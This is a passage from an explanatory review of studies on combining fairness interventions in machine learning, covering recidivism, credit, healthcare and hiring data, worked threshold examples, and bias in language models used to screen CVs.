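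|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, uncorrected | 0.867 | 0.653 | 0.308 | 1.000 |
| Decision tree, three interventions | 0.889 | 0.757 | 0.112 | 0.308 |
| Random forest, uncorrected | 0.907 | 0.824 | 0.032 | 0.063 |

A hospital that compared models before choosing a fairness method would have avoided most of the problem. At least one of the reported improvements is also doubtful. Souligne and colleagues say that a combination reduced the equalized odds gap of a support vector machine, another standard classifier, by 0.362 to 0.138. But they report a gap of 0.174 for the uncorrected model, which would make the reduction 0.036. They also do not report results for pre-processing plus post-processing separately from the other combinations, so their averages are weak evidence about that pairing.

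### Pairs that fall outside the range of their parts

Two methods combined can perform better than either does alone, or worse than either. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested 21 pairs in credit scoring, using 50 simulated datasets of 5,000 borrowers and the German Credit data. They kept each method's settings from when it was used alone. The table shows some of their accuracy results for one protected attribute.

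| Data | First method alone | Second method alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Reweighing, 0.61 | Reject option, 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Simulation | Reweighing, about 0.6 | Training penalty, about 0.6 | 0.74 |
| German Credit | Training penalty, 0.61 | Reject option, 0.64 | 0.67 |
| German Credit | Training penalty, 0.61 | Platt scaling, 0.49 | 0.37 |
| German Credit | Training constraint, 0.65 | Platt scaling, 0.49 | 0.70 |

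The first row shows a pre-processing method paired with a post-processing method, and the pair was much less accurate than either method alone. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues found that such large losses were uncommon in the simulation and that a pair usually did at least as well as the worse of its two methods. They see the gains as a sign that methods from different stages can reinforce each other.

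Some of the best results can be explained more simply by a model that approves everyone. In the simulation, 17 per cent of borrowers default, so approving everyone is right 83 per cent of the time and treats all groups alike. In a version with two protected attributes, the pair the study highlights, feature repair with a training constraint, had an accuracy of 0.83 and a fairness gap of 0.00. The accuracy of reject-option classification ranged from 0.17, the same as refusing everyone, to 0.83. On German Credit, where 30 per cent of borrowers are bad risks, the most accurate pair in the table reached 0.70, the same as approving everyone.

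These matches do not prove that the models gave everyone the same answer, but the selection rates would show whether they did. The same concern applies to the training penalty combined with Platt scaling. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues present this combination as exceptionally fair because its fairness gap was only 0.03, compared with 0.27 and 0.11 for the two methods used separately. But it classified only 37 per cent of borrowers correctly, not far above the 30 per cent it would get by refusing them all.

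The gain was even larger on one simulated dataset. Reweighing alone classified about 4 per cent of borrowers correctly, the training penalty alone about 7 per cent, and the two together about 97 per cent. Reversing the answers of a yes-or-no model that is wrong 96 per cent of the time would make it right 96 per cent of the time, so the jump looks more like the result of a reversed score or label than a benefit of combining the interventions.

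The study's fairness measure can also hide disparities. In the formula as printed, a gap in false positive rates can cancel an opposite gap in false negative rates, so the original hiring model would score 0.075 instead of 0.225. Treating one group more leniently usually raises its false positives and lowers its false negatives, so the formula is least sensitive to a very common kind of unfairness.

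Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also noticed that the last method in a pair tended to have the most influence on the result. In the simulation, every pair that ended with Platt scaling had an accuracy of about 0.5, whatever came before it. The pattern also appears in the rankings by Ghai and colleagues, where all ten options with the largest gaps in true positive rates ended with calibrated odds, and seven of the ten with the smallest gaps ended with the equalized odds correction. This is unsurprising, since the last method can overwrite earlier decisions and no later step corrects its mistakes. A team with limited time would probably learn more from comparing final corrections than from trying many ways to prepare the data for one of them.

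### Two recidivism datasets

In *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025) report the clearest figures for combining pre- and post-processing. They tested six methods and 20 combinations on 5,278 COMPAS records and on RisCanvi, a dataset of 2,885 people released from prisons in Catalonia. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. Each set of three figures in the table gives the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, in that order.

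| Method | COMPAS gaps | COMPAS accuracy | RisCanvi gaps | RisCanvi accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250, 0.025, 0.180 | 0.68 | 0.059, 0.011, 0.045 | 0.72 |
| Reweighing | 0.097, 0.094, 0.031 | 0.66 | 0.046, 0.011, 0.039 | 0.71 |
| Feature repair | 0.284, 0.281, 0.211 | 0.67 | 0.079, 0.056, 0.067 | 0.71 |
| Equalized odds | 0.040, 0.014, 0.015 | 0.64 | 0.016, 0.033, 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Reject option | 0.270, 0.287, 0.183 | 0.68 | 0.079, 0.056, 0.066 | 0.71 |
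| Reweighing + equalized odds | 0.034, 0.001, 0.002 | 0.64 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.002 | 0.71 |
| Feature repair + equalized odds | 0.032, 0.007, 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.010, 0.007, 0.0001 | 0.74 |
| Reweighing + reject option | 0.081, 0.091, 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.086, 0.092, 0.075 | 0.71 |
| Feature repair + reject option | 0.288, 0.300, 0.207 | 0.68 | 0.023, 0.028, 0.011 | 0.74 |

Both pairs that ended with the equalized odds correction had smaller gaps than the correction alone on every measure in both datasets, and neither was less accurate. This is the best result for combining pre- and post-processing in these studies. The pairs that ended with reject-option classification had inconsistent results. Feature repair followed by the reject option left larger gaps than no intervention on COMPAS, but smaller gaps in selection rates and false positive rates on RisCanvi. Reweighing followed by the reject option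 narrowed the gap in selection rates on COMPAS but widened all three gaps on RisCanvi.

The improvements over the equalized odds correction alone are small, however, and some of the gaps are suspiciously close to zero. The COMPAS test set had about 1,580 people, so chance alone would typically move the selection gap by around 2.5 percentage points in a single split. A gap of 0.001 in true positive rates could arise if positive and negative gaps cancelled across the ten runs, or if the researchers fitted the output correction on the test records. They describe a 70:30 split into training and test data but do not mention a third set for fitting the correction. Either cause would make the method look more reliable than it would be for new defendants.

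Averaging the published results by number of interventions seems to make a strong case for combining.

| Interventions | COMPAS selection gap | COMPAS accuracy | RisCanvi selection gap | RisCanvi accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.68 | 0.059 | 0.72 |
| One | 0.130 | 0.66 | 0.061 | 0.71 |
| Two | 0.064 | 0.66 | 0.044 | 0.72 |
| Three | 0.042 | 0.67 | 0.024 | 0.71 |

Much of this trend comes from the equalized odds correction, which is one of the six single methods but appears in a third of the pairs and half of the sets of three. Alone, it left selection gaps of 0.040 on COMPAS and 0.016 on RisCanvi. The eight combinations that included it left gaps of 0.032 to 0.038 on COMPAS and 0.005 to 0.011 on RisCanvi. Adding one or two methods to it therefore narrowed the selection gap by about one percentage point at most, much less than the improvement in the averages. Some of these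 combinations did improve accuracy on COMPAS, reaching 0.66 compared with 0.64 for the correction alone.

Farayola and colleagues conclude that combinations consistently outperform single methods. For each single method in their results, at least one combination was as good or better on all five of their measures. But they tested 20 combinations and only six single methods, which gave combinations more chances to come out ahead. On RisCanvi, 5 of the 20 combinations and 4 of the 6 single methods left a larger selection gap than the uncorrected model. Combining feature repair with exponentiated gradient more than doubled the gap, from 0.059 to 0.135.

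Reweighing seems to have had no effect in three of the three-method combinations, where removing it changes none of the ten published figures. For example, combining reweighing with exponentiated gradient and the reject option gave exactly the same results on both datasets as using only exponentiated gradient and the reject option. The training method may have ignored the weights. The averages count these runs as three-stage combinations, although they behaved like pairs.

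### Healthcare

In healthcare, the best single method has varied from task to task. *Accuracy-fairness trade-off in ML for healthcare* (Dehghani, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) compared single-stage and multi-stage approaches on three clinical problems. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot predict patients' groups from its outputs, improved fairness by 95 per cent in breast cancer diagnosis without reducing accuracy. Reweighing worked best for predicting strokes, improving fairness by 41 per cent, and reject-option classification improved fairness by nearly 50 per cent in detecting Alzheimer's disease.

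Each of these methods acts at a different stage, so a rule such as "always correct the outputs" would have missed the best choice in two of the three tasks. Dehghani and colleagues found that using several stages did not consistently improve results, and that fairness gains often came with lower accuracy. The percentages they report are relative changes, so they don't show how large the differences in patients' treatment were. A 95 per cent improvement could mean narrowing a gap from 40 points to 2 or from 2 points to 0.1.

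Kennedy and colleagues had much more data and used their Irish healthcare records to predict which members would give negative feedback. They chose feature repair, exponentiated gradient and the equalized odds correction because that combination had done well in earlier work on recidivism. They compared nine groups, defined by race, gender and age, with white men aged 65 or over. The table shows their published results averaged over the nine groups.

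| Method | Average selection gap | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.219 | 0.27 |
| Feature repair | 0.239 | 0.27 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.038 | 0.25 |
| Equalized odds | 0.223 | 0.25 |
| Feature repair + equalized odds | 0.224 | 0.24 |
| Feature repair + exponentiated gradient | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Exponentiated gradient + equalized odds | 0.030 | 0.26 |
| All three | 0.078 | 0.26 |

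Combining pre-processing and post-processing did not narrow the average gap, and it had the lowest average F1 score. The F1 score fell for six of the nine groups. For black men aged 65 or over, it dropped from 0.26 to 0.16. Asian men in the same age range had a disparate impact ratio of 0.33 before any correction and 0.40 after both steps.

Exponentiated gradient accounted for almost all of the improvement. Alone, it raised the ratio for older Asian men to 0.99. Adding the equalized odds correction reduced the average selection gap slightly further, from 3.8 percentage points to 3.0, but adding feature repair more than doubled the gap. Kennedy and colleagues say that interventions at several stages outperform single ones. Exponentiated gradient with the equalized odds correction did, but only by a little. The comparison is also imperfect because they tested the versions with output correction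 on a different, smaller set of records.

The equalized odds correction had worked well on both recidivism datasets, so its failure here is surprising. Kennedy and colleagues treated older white men as the privileged group and everyone else as unprivileged. If their software fitted one correction for all the unprivileged groups, it could not have given older Asian men the much larger adjustment they needed. In that case, the result is stronger evidence about using a two-group method on ten groups than about pre-processing and post-processing in general.

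### Why the averages disagree

Some studies compare the average combination with the average single method, and others emphasise the best combination. A company deciding whether to add reweighing to a threshold correction it already uses needs a different comparison, between the pair and the threshold correction alone. The pair performed better in the recidivism data but showed no benefit in the Irish healthcare data.

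Default settings may also have put combinations at a disadvantage. Ghai et al. and Pérez-Peralta et al. gave each method the same settings in combination as alone. If each method in a pair closes most of the gap alone, using both can overcorrect, as when the hiring company applied its old thresholds to a reweighted model. Milder versions of the methods might have worked better together. Pérez-Peralta et al. leave such tuning to future research. Tuning would also help single methods, so a fair test would have to give them the same number of tuning attempts as combinations.

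Small datasets make the differences harder to interpret. If a study holds back 300 German Credit records for testing, fewer than 60 are likely to come from borrowers aged 25 or under, and fewer still from borrowers in that group who defaulted. Ghai and colleagues used three random splits, which are too few to reliably tell apart the middle-ranked options in a list of 60. The Irish data are large enough to avoid most of this problem, but they come from one organisation and cover one prediction task.

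The studies also overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. Two of them use COMPAS and two use German Credit. Ghai and colleagues, Farayola and colleagues, and Kennedy and colleagues all used IBM's AI Fairness 360 library, so a quirk in its code could affect all three. Five researchers worked on both the recidivism and Irish healthcare studies.

The choice of fairness measure can change the result even within one dataset. Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2025) observe in *FAIR-CARE* that most evaluation frameworks use only a few fairness measures. Using many, as Ghai and colleagues did, creates a different problem if the summary weights them equally, because a company usually cares about some much more than others.

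On COMPAS, for example, exponentiated gradient alone was 67 per cent accurate and left a selection gap of 3.6 percentage points. Reweighing followed by the equalized odds correction left a similar gap of 3.4 points but was only 64 per cent accurate. A company that wanted only equal selection rates would choose exponentiated gradient for its accuracy. But that method also left gaps of 8 points in true positive rates and nearly 9 in false positive rates, while the combination almost eliminated both, so a company would have reason to choose the combination if it wanted equal error rates.

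## When does combining raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

The comparative studies mostly measured accuracy against recorded labels. If those labels are wrong, an intervention that finds more suitable people can appear to lower accuracy. Suppose 300 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group is truly suitable. In both groups, 80 per cent of suitable people and 20 per cent of unsuitable people pass a test. The recruiters labelled the men correctly but labelled half of the suitable women unsuitable, whatever their test result.

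| Women | Truly suitable | Recorded as suitable | Recorded as unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test (50) | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Failed the test (50) | 10 | 5 | 45 |

Most women who passed have a negative label in the records, so the model that best fits the records shortlists the men who passed and rejects every woman. Its decisions match the records for 75 per cent of the women but are actually correct for only 50 per cent.

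Suppose the company requires equal true positive rates for men and women. Shortlisting everyone who passed meets this requirement even on the faulty records, because among people with positive labels, 80 per cent of the men and 20 of the 25 women passed. Rejecting everyone would also equalise the rates, but it would add 90 mistakes about men and avoid only ten recorded mistakes about women, so the algorithm shortlists those who passed. Its measured accuracy for women falls from 75 to 65 per cent, while its true accuracy for them rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

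### When a fairness constraint finds the right rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that this can happen over a wide range of conditions. They assume that the best possible rule selects the same share of each group and makes random errors at the same rate in both. The recruiters' bias must strike suitable women at random, and the company must have unlimited data. If women make up a share r of applicants, the best rule has an error rate e, and recruiters mislabel a share v of suitable women, then training with an equal opportunity constraint finds the best rule when

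(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2v) − e] > 0.

In the example, the sum is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, which is positive because the men's accurate records outweigh the women's faulty ones. If women made up more than three quarters of the applicants, the sum would be negative and the algorithm would reject everyone.

The result depends on which fairness constraint is used. Equalized odds would rule out the best rule here, because 20 per cent of the men with negative labels passed the test, compared with 40 per cent of the women with negative labels. Blum and Stangl also dismissed demographic parity, but Sharma and Deshpande (2023) later derived conditions under which it works, in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* This example meets those conditions because half of each group passed.

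Reweighing works here too. To match the men's base rate, each woman with a positive label must count three times as much as a woman with a negative one. The women who passed then have a weighted total of 60 positive labels to 30 negative, and the model shortlists them.

Blum and Stangl also describe a case in which reweighing does nothing because two faults in the data offset each other in the base rate. Suppose a quarter of each group is suitable, and a test identifies them perfectly. Of 120 women, 30 are suitable, but recruiters mislabel 15 of them, and the records omit 60 of the 90 unsuitable women. That leaves 15 positive labels among 60 women, which matches the men's base rate, so every weight is 1. Yet the women who passed the test have 15 positive and 15 negative labels, so a learner makes as many errors on the labels by rejecting them as by shortlisting them. An equal opportunity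 constraint makes it shortlist them. A company that had already reweighed its data would benefit from adding the constraint, although the constraint would also have worked alone.

Sharma and Deshpande's analysis explains why group thresholds can often achieve the same result. If recruiters mislabel a random fraction v of suitable women as unsuitable, a woman's true probability η of being suitable becomes (1 − v)η in the records. In the first example, this lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 for women who passed and from 0.2 to 0.1 for women who failed. Women who passed still rank higher, so a cut-off of 0.3 for women selects the right people. If recruiters instead underrated mainly women with career breaks, the order could change, and thresholds alone would not be enough.

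How well a fairness constraint works also depends on the amount of training data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated data in which some of a minority's positive records, those of suitable people, were missing. They then trained a simple seven-parameter model under an equalized odds constraint. Its decisions matched the best rule's for 84 per cent of people with 300 training records, 94 per cent with 3,000 and 98 per cent with 30,000. At 3,000 records, an unconstrained model came closer to the best rule than the constrained one when a fifth or fewer of the minority's positive records were missing.

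Unequal base rates hurt the constrained model more than small samples did. When the best rule selected 50 per cent of the minority and 80 per cent of the majority, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42 per cent of the minority, even with 30,000 records. The constraint also failed when the two groups' labels were wrong at different rates. Blum and Stangl had already shown that equalized odds cannot recover from label bias and had recommended equal opportunity, so this failure weakens their case less than it appears to.

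Whether a gap in base rates results from bias is partly a moral question. Leininger and colleagues define a fair world as one in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. In that world, base rates are equal and fairness no longer conflicts with accuracy. They justify this assumption for cases where the observed gap comes entirely from historical discrimination and faulty data collection. But past discrimination can produce real differences, for example in borrowers' wealth. A lender that adopted this standard could then predict repayments in the fair world more accurately but actual repayments less accurately.

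### Tests against two sets of labels

Researchers can check these arguments when they have both biased and more trustworthy labels for the same people. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, created such a dataset from the records of Portuguese school students. Human annotators were given prompts that biased them against boys, then predicted how each student would do. The students' actual results are the more trustworthy labels.

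Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used a range of fairness methods to train models on the annotators' predictions. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against those predictions but more accurate when scored against the students' actual results, and the methods that had looked best on the biased labels did worse on the actual results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), whose method has developers write their assumptions about the bias into the model, reports a similar reversal on the student data. That method had a higher F1 score than its competitors on the true labels, while the competitors appeared better on the biased ones. The dataset has only 856 students, so it is better evidence that rankings can reverse than of which method is best.

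Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, took datasets with little initial disparity, altered the training records in known ways and tested the models on unaltered records. To create label bias, they subtracted points from one group's results before deciding who had passed. Under this bias, reject-option classification aimed at selection rates or true positive rates gave the best results on the unaltered records, though it looked poor on the altered ones. Label massaging and the equalized odds correction looked good on the altered records but lost a great deal of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

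In the dataset these results come from, men were the penalised group and made up 82 per cent of students. This may partly explain why massaging failed, because massaging preserves the total number of positive labels. If bias cut the men's pass rate from 48 to 20 per cent and left the women's at 48, massaging would bring both rates to about 25 per cent.

The results changed when Legast and colleagues left the labels alone and instead removed successful members of one group and unsuccessful members of the other. Reweighing improved both fairness and accuracy, but massaging and the reject option, when aimed at selection rates, turned the disparity against the privileged group. So the same output correction can help on one dataset and do harm on another. Legast and colleagues did not combine methods or test data with both faults, where reweighing followed by an output correction might have been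 useful.

### How a second stage can help

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, by Jiang and Nachum (2019), argues that a company should try to recover the unbiased labels by weighting the training examples, instead of training on biased labels and enforcing fairness during or after training. A company that accepts this argument may still need thresholds, because weights and thresholds can correct different faults. In the earlier career-break example, repairing the ranking raises accuracy for women from 40 to 60 per cent, which thresholds alone could not do.

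The size of the gap left for the thresholds to close affects how much they lower accuracy. In the earlier example where each group's probabilities were spread evenly, moving a group's cut-off a distance d from 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.25d². A move of 0.10 reduces it by 1.25 percentage points and a move of 0.05 by 0.31. If a first stage halves the gap by removing errors, the thresholds therefore lower accuracy by only a quarter as much. But if the first stage halves the gap by shifting the effective cut-off, as reweighing would in that example, the second stage completes the same 0.10 move and the total loss is still 1.25 points.

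Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, ran nine pipelines on seven datasets and found that the benefit of combining interventions depended on how unfair the uncorrected model was. When that model's disparate impact ratio was below 0.6 and pre-processing left it below 0.8, adding reject-option classification raised the ratio every time, but adding ThresholdOptimizer did not help. When the uncorrected ratio was above 0.6, pre-processing was usually enough, and further steps changed little.

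These gains in fairness came with lower measured accuracy, and the loss was larger on Adult, where the model started out very unfair, than on COMPAS. A weak baseline can improve in both fairness and accuracy, as the decision tree in the stroke study did, but an ordinary random forest did even better in that study.

### Correcting the same gap twice

Nagireddy and colleagues found the opposite when pre-processing had already brought the ratio close to 1. Later steps often overcorrected and left the model substantially unfair to the privileged group.

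The hiring company made the same mistake earlier, when it applied its old thresholds to a reweighed model. A simpler example, with 100 men and 100 women whose base rates are 60 and 40 per cent, shows how the mistake affects accuracy. The model sorts each group into four bands. If the new model fits the weighted data perfectly, reweighing changes the scores as follows.

| Group and number | Positive labels | Original score | Score after reweighing |
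|---|---|---|---|
| 30 men | 27 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 20 men | 13 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 20 men | 11 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 30 men | 9 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 30 women | 21 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 20 women | 9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20 women | 7 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 30 women | 3 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the original model shortlists 70 men and 30 women. The company equalises the numbers by setting cut-offs of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. Later it reweights its data and retrains the model but keeps those cut-offs. The second band of men, which now scores 0.55, no longer qualifies, and the third band of women, which now scores 0.45, now qualifies.

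| | Men and women shortlisted | True positive rates, men and women | Accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, cut-off 0.5 | 70, 30 | 0.85, 0.53 | 72% | 0.790 |
| Original model, cut-offs 0.6 and 0.4 | 50, 50 | 0.67, 0.75 | 70% | 0.790 |
| Reweighed model, old cut-offs | 30, 70 | 0.45, 0.93 | 64% | 0.786 |
| Reweighed model, refitted cut-offs | 50, 50 | 0.67, 0.75 | 70% | 0.786 |

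The old cut-offs turn a 40-point gap favouring men into a 40-point gap favouring women, and accuracy drops to 64 per cent. Refitting puts both cut-offs back at 0.5 and removes the error. Reweighing adds nothing in this case, because the refitted pipeline selects the same people as the original model with separate cut-offs.

Refitting helps only if the company uses appropriate records. In the first example, 50 women passed the test and 50 failed. If the labels were instead right, but half of the suitable women were missing from the records, the records would contain 30 women who passed and 45 who failed. The pass rate in the records would then be 40 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men. Shortlisting everyone who passed would select actual male and female applicants at the same rate, but in the records it would appear to favour men by ten points. To close this apparent gap, the company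 might also shortlist a sixth of the women who failed. It would then select 58 per cent of actual female applicants and 50 per cent of male applicants, and its accuracy for women would fall from 80 to 75 per cent.

Combining stages can also backfire when they target different fairness measures. If training equalises true positive rates and the thresholds then equalise selection rates, the final step can reopen the gap that training closed, and any accuracy lost during training may bring no benefit. Nagireddy and colleagues advise choosing compatible settings, such as a demographic parity constraint in training if a later reject-option step targets the disparate impact ratio.

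Splitting the records between stages also adds noise. With 120 suitable women, a true positive rate of 0.80 has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. If the company divides the women equally among training, threshold fitting and testing, the standard error in each part rises to 6.3 points. A second stage that would remove a three-point gap in a large dataset may mostly fit noise here.

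### Ranking, decisions and group errors

In the last table, accuracy falls from 70 to 64 per cent with the old cut-offs, while ROC AUC hardly changes. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive label scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, counting ties as half. It stays at 0.771 within each group because reweighing preserved the ranking among the men and among the women. The overall figure falls slightly because one band of women moved above a band of men.

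On a large US dataset about public health insurance, Defrance and colleagues found that group thresholds matched an uncorrected model's accuracy of 78.8 per cent but lowered ROC AUC from 81.2 to about 69.5 per cent. ROC AUC fell even when they allowed as much disparity as the uncorrected model had, so the fairness constraint was not the main reason. The threshold method outputs yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, which gives everyone on the shortlist the same rank. In the worked example, replacing the original scores with the original decisions would lower ROC AUC from 0.79 to 0.72 without changing who gets shortlisted.

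Whether that loss matters depends on how the company uses the model. If recruiters interview everyone on the shortlist, they lose nothing. If they work down the list in order of score, they need the ranking, and a method designed to keep scores may suit them better. Defrance and colleagues tested one training penalty that met every limit they set on differences in average scores without lowering ROC AUC.

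The same benchmark supports finishing with thresholds when a company needs only decisions. Very small gaps were hard to reach with pre-processing alone. In one test, Defrance and colleagues compared groups by sex, age and race separately and required every selection rate to be within 10 per cent of the average. Only two of the ten methods met this requirement: group thresholds, with 77.5 per cent accuracy, and exponentiated gradient, with 49.6 per cent.

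Neither accuracy nor ROC AUC shows who is affected by the errors. In the worked example, separate cut-offs on the original model lower accuracy by only two percentage points and leave ROC AUC unchanged. But 11 of the 60 men with positive labels lose their places, and nine more of the 40 women with positive labels gain places. If recruiters had wrongly given positive labels to some of those men and denied them to some of the women, the true accuracy of the shortlist could have risen.

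## Does the argument hold for pretrained language models?

In most of the comparisons so far, a single team used small tables of personal data and controlled the records, the training and the thresholds. A company that screens CVs with a language model usually controls much less. A large AI developer has pretrained the model to predict text, using an enormous collection of documents. A software vendor may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as past CVs and recruiters' verdicts. The hiring company supplies the instructions that accompany each CV (the prompt) and decides what to do with the model's answer.

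### Four stages with different owners

| Stage | Who usually controls it | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer | Rebalance the text, or retrain the model to weaken stereotypes |
| Fine-tuning | Vendor, or a company with its own data | Correct the labelled examples, or add a fairness penalty |
| Prompt | Vendor or hiring company | Tell the model to ignore race and sex |
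| Output | Vendor or hiring company | Set a cut-off for each group |

A prompt fits poorly into the usual three categories because it changes neither the training data nor the model's parameters and takes effect before there is an output to correct. Defrance and colleagues note that research on language models has added a fourth category, intra-processing. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a Python package of fairness methods, defines it as changing a model's behaviour without further training.

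Correcting outputs can also be harder. Defrance and colleagues point out that most post-processing methods need a probability. A language model that answers only "yes" or "no" may not supply one, in which case the company could only reverse some of the answers, for example at random.

Divided control makes it hard to know where a correction would work. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers still know little about how a developer's choices affect fairness in later uses, and recommends that developers study this and disclose whom they supply. Vendors also face legal risk. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination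 against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Bias before and after fine-tuning

If stereotypes from pretraining determined a finished system's decisions, the pretrained model's developer could correct them once for every user. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this idea on RoBERTa, an early language model. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies and to flag toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they removed biased associations from the model's representations of words, added random noise to those representations, or skipped pretraining.

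These changes altered the model's associations but had little effect on its decisions. At every strength of debiasing, the model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she". The fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10 per cent increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio of the two true positive rates. Reducing the pretrained bias by as much as the debiasing method did for nurses was associated with a rise of only 0.5 per cent.

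Simple corrections to the fine-tuning data did not work either. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation left almost the same pattern of gaps, with a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after. In the other task, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity group from the fine-tuning data barely reduced the pretrained model's gaps, and skipping pretraining while keeping those comments left the largest gaps. Deleting the comments and also skipping pretraining brought the average gap to about zero and removed the original pattern.

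The model could learn the same prejudice from either the pretraining text or the fine-tuning data, so removing one source left the other. This is a clear case for acting at two stages, but skipping pretraining is not a practical remedy, because it reduced the model's accuracy on the comments from 94 per cent to 67.

Other ways of correcting a model before fine-tuning have worked better. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that training a language model on one or more tasks with a fairness objective, replacing its final layer, and then fine-tuning it on a new task without any fairness method can reduce bias in the new task. More of the correction survives than in Steed and colleagues' work, perhaps because this method changes how the model makes decisions, whereas theirs edited the representations of words.

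Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, asked newer models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the stereotypical answer an average probability of 78 per cent and the other answer 22 per cent. Their method, fairness-aware unlearning, trains the model to make the stereotypical answer less likely and the other more likely. It also penalises any difference between the two probabilities and any change in how the model responds to neutral prompts. The penalty on the difference matters because ordinary unlearning pushed two of the three models almost completely to the opposite stereotype.

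Fairness-aware unlearning cut Llama's gap between the two answers from 56 percentage points to 6. Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and corrected models to predict income from Adult records rewritten as text. The selection gap, measured by demographic parity difference, was 0.308 with the original model and 0.303 with the corrected one, so it fell by less than 2 per cent while the gap between answers fell by 90 per cent. The selection gap fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, usually only slightly. In the ninth, Llama on German Credit, it rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

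### Bias before and after prompting

Prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so more of its original bias may survive. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 3,160 sentences, each containing two occupations and a pronoun. The models had to say which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the researchers measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, then from its answers to multiple-choice questions.

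The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, so the same occupations stayed biased in the same direction, but the size of the bias could still change. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22 percentage points to 10 under prompting, while in Falcon 40B it fell only from 29 to 28. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not prove that the original bias caused the later one.

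Prompts designed to remove bias had mixed results. Asking Llama 3 8B to identify stereotypes before answering increased its average bias from 28 points to 29. Replacing gendered terms with neutral placeholders, then asking again with the original terms, reduced it to 6. In the other three models, however, the bias that remained after the placeholder method still had a correlation of 0.88 or more with the original bias. Telling Llama 3 8B that most people in each occupation were of the less stereotypical sex reduced its average bias to 9 points and made the correlation with the original bias negative, so many of the remaining biases were in the opposite direction.

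### Why associations and decisions can disagree

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from their measures. Steed and colleagues compared the probabilities of pronouns in short sentences with true positive rates for biographies, which are very different quantities. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure before and after prompting and found a strong relationship. But they also studied newer models, a different task and prompting instead of fine-tuning, so the measures may not account for all of the disagreement.

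A decision task also gives the model information besides sex. An Adult record includes occupation, age and working hours, whereas a question about who struggles to repay loans distinguishes people only by sex. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to predict the recorded labels, so even a model that began with no stereotypes would learn from Adult to predict high incomes more often for men.

The effect of a model's stereotypes on decisions also depends on how many applicants score near the cut-off. Suppose the stereotypes lower every woman's score by 0.05, and the company shortlists everyone who scores above 0.5. The women who lose their places are those who would otherwise have scored between 0.50 and 0.55, which could be two in 100 or 20 in 100. A test of the model's associations would give the same result in either case, so the company also has to measure decisions on its own applicants.

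### Language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues measured decisions directly by giving 14 models pairs of CVs for real US job advertisements. The CVs in each pair were identical except for the applicant's name, and each model received 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended applicants with typically white names for a phone screen 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A field experiment with large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men.

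Only one model in the study dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence of a general change between generations, but it shows the danger of keeping an old correction after a model changes. If a company adjusts its decisions by 2.1 points to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names, then switches to Llama 3.1 8B, which favours Black names by 3.0 points, the old adjustment would widen the gap to about 5 points. The company might not notice a similar problem if its vendor changed the model, because vendors may update their models without telling customers.

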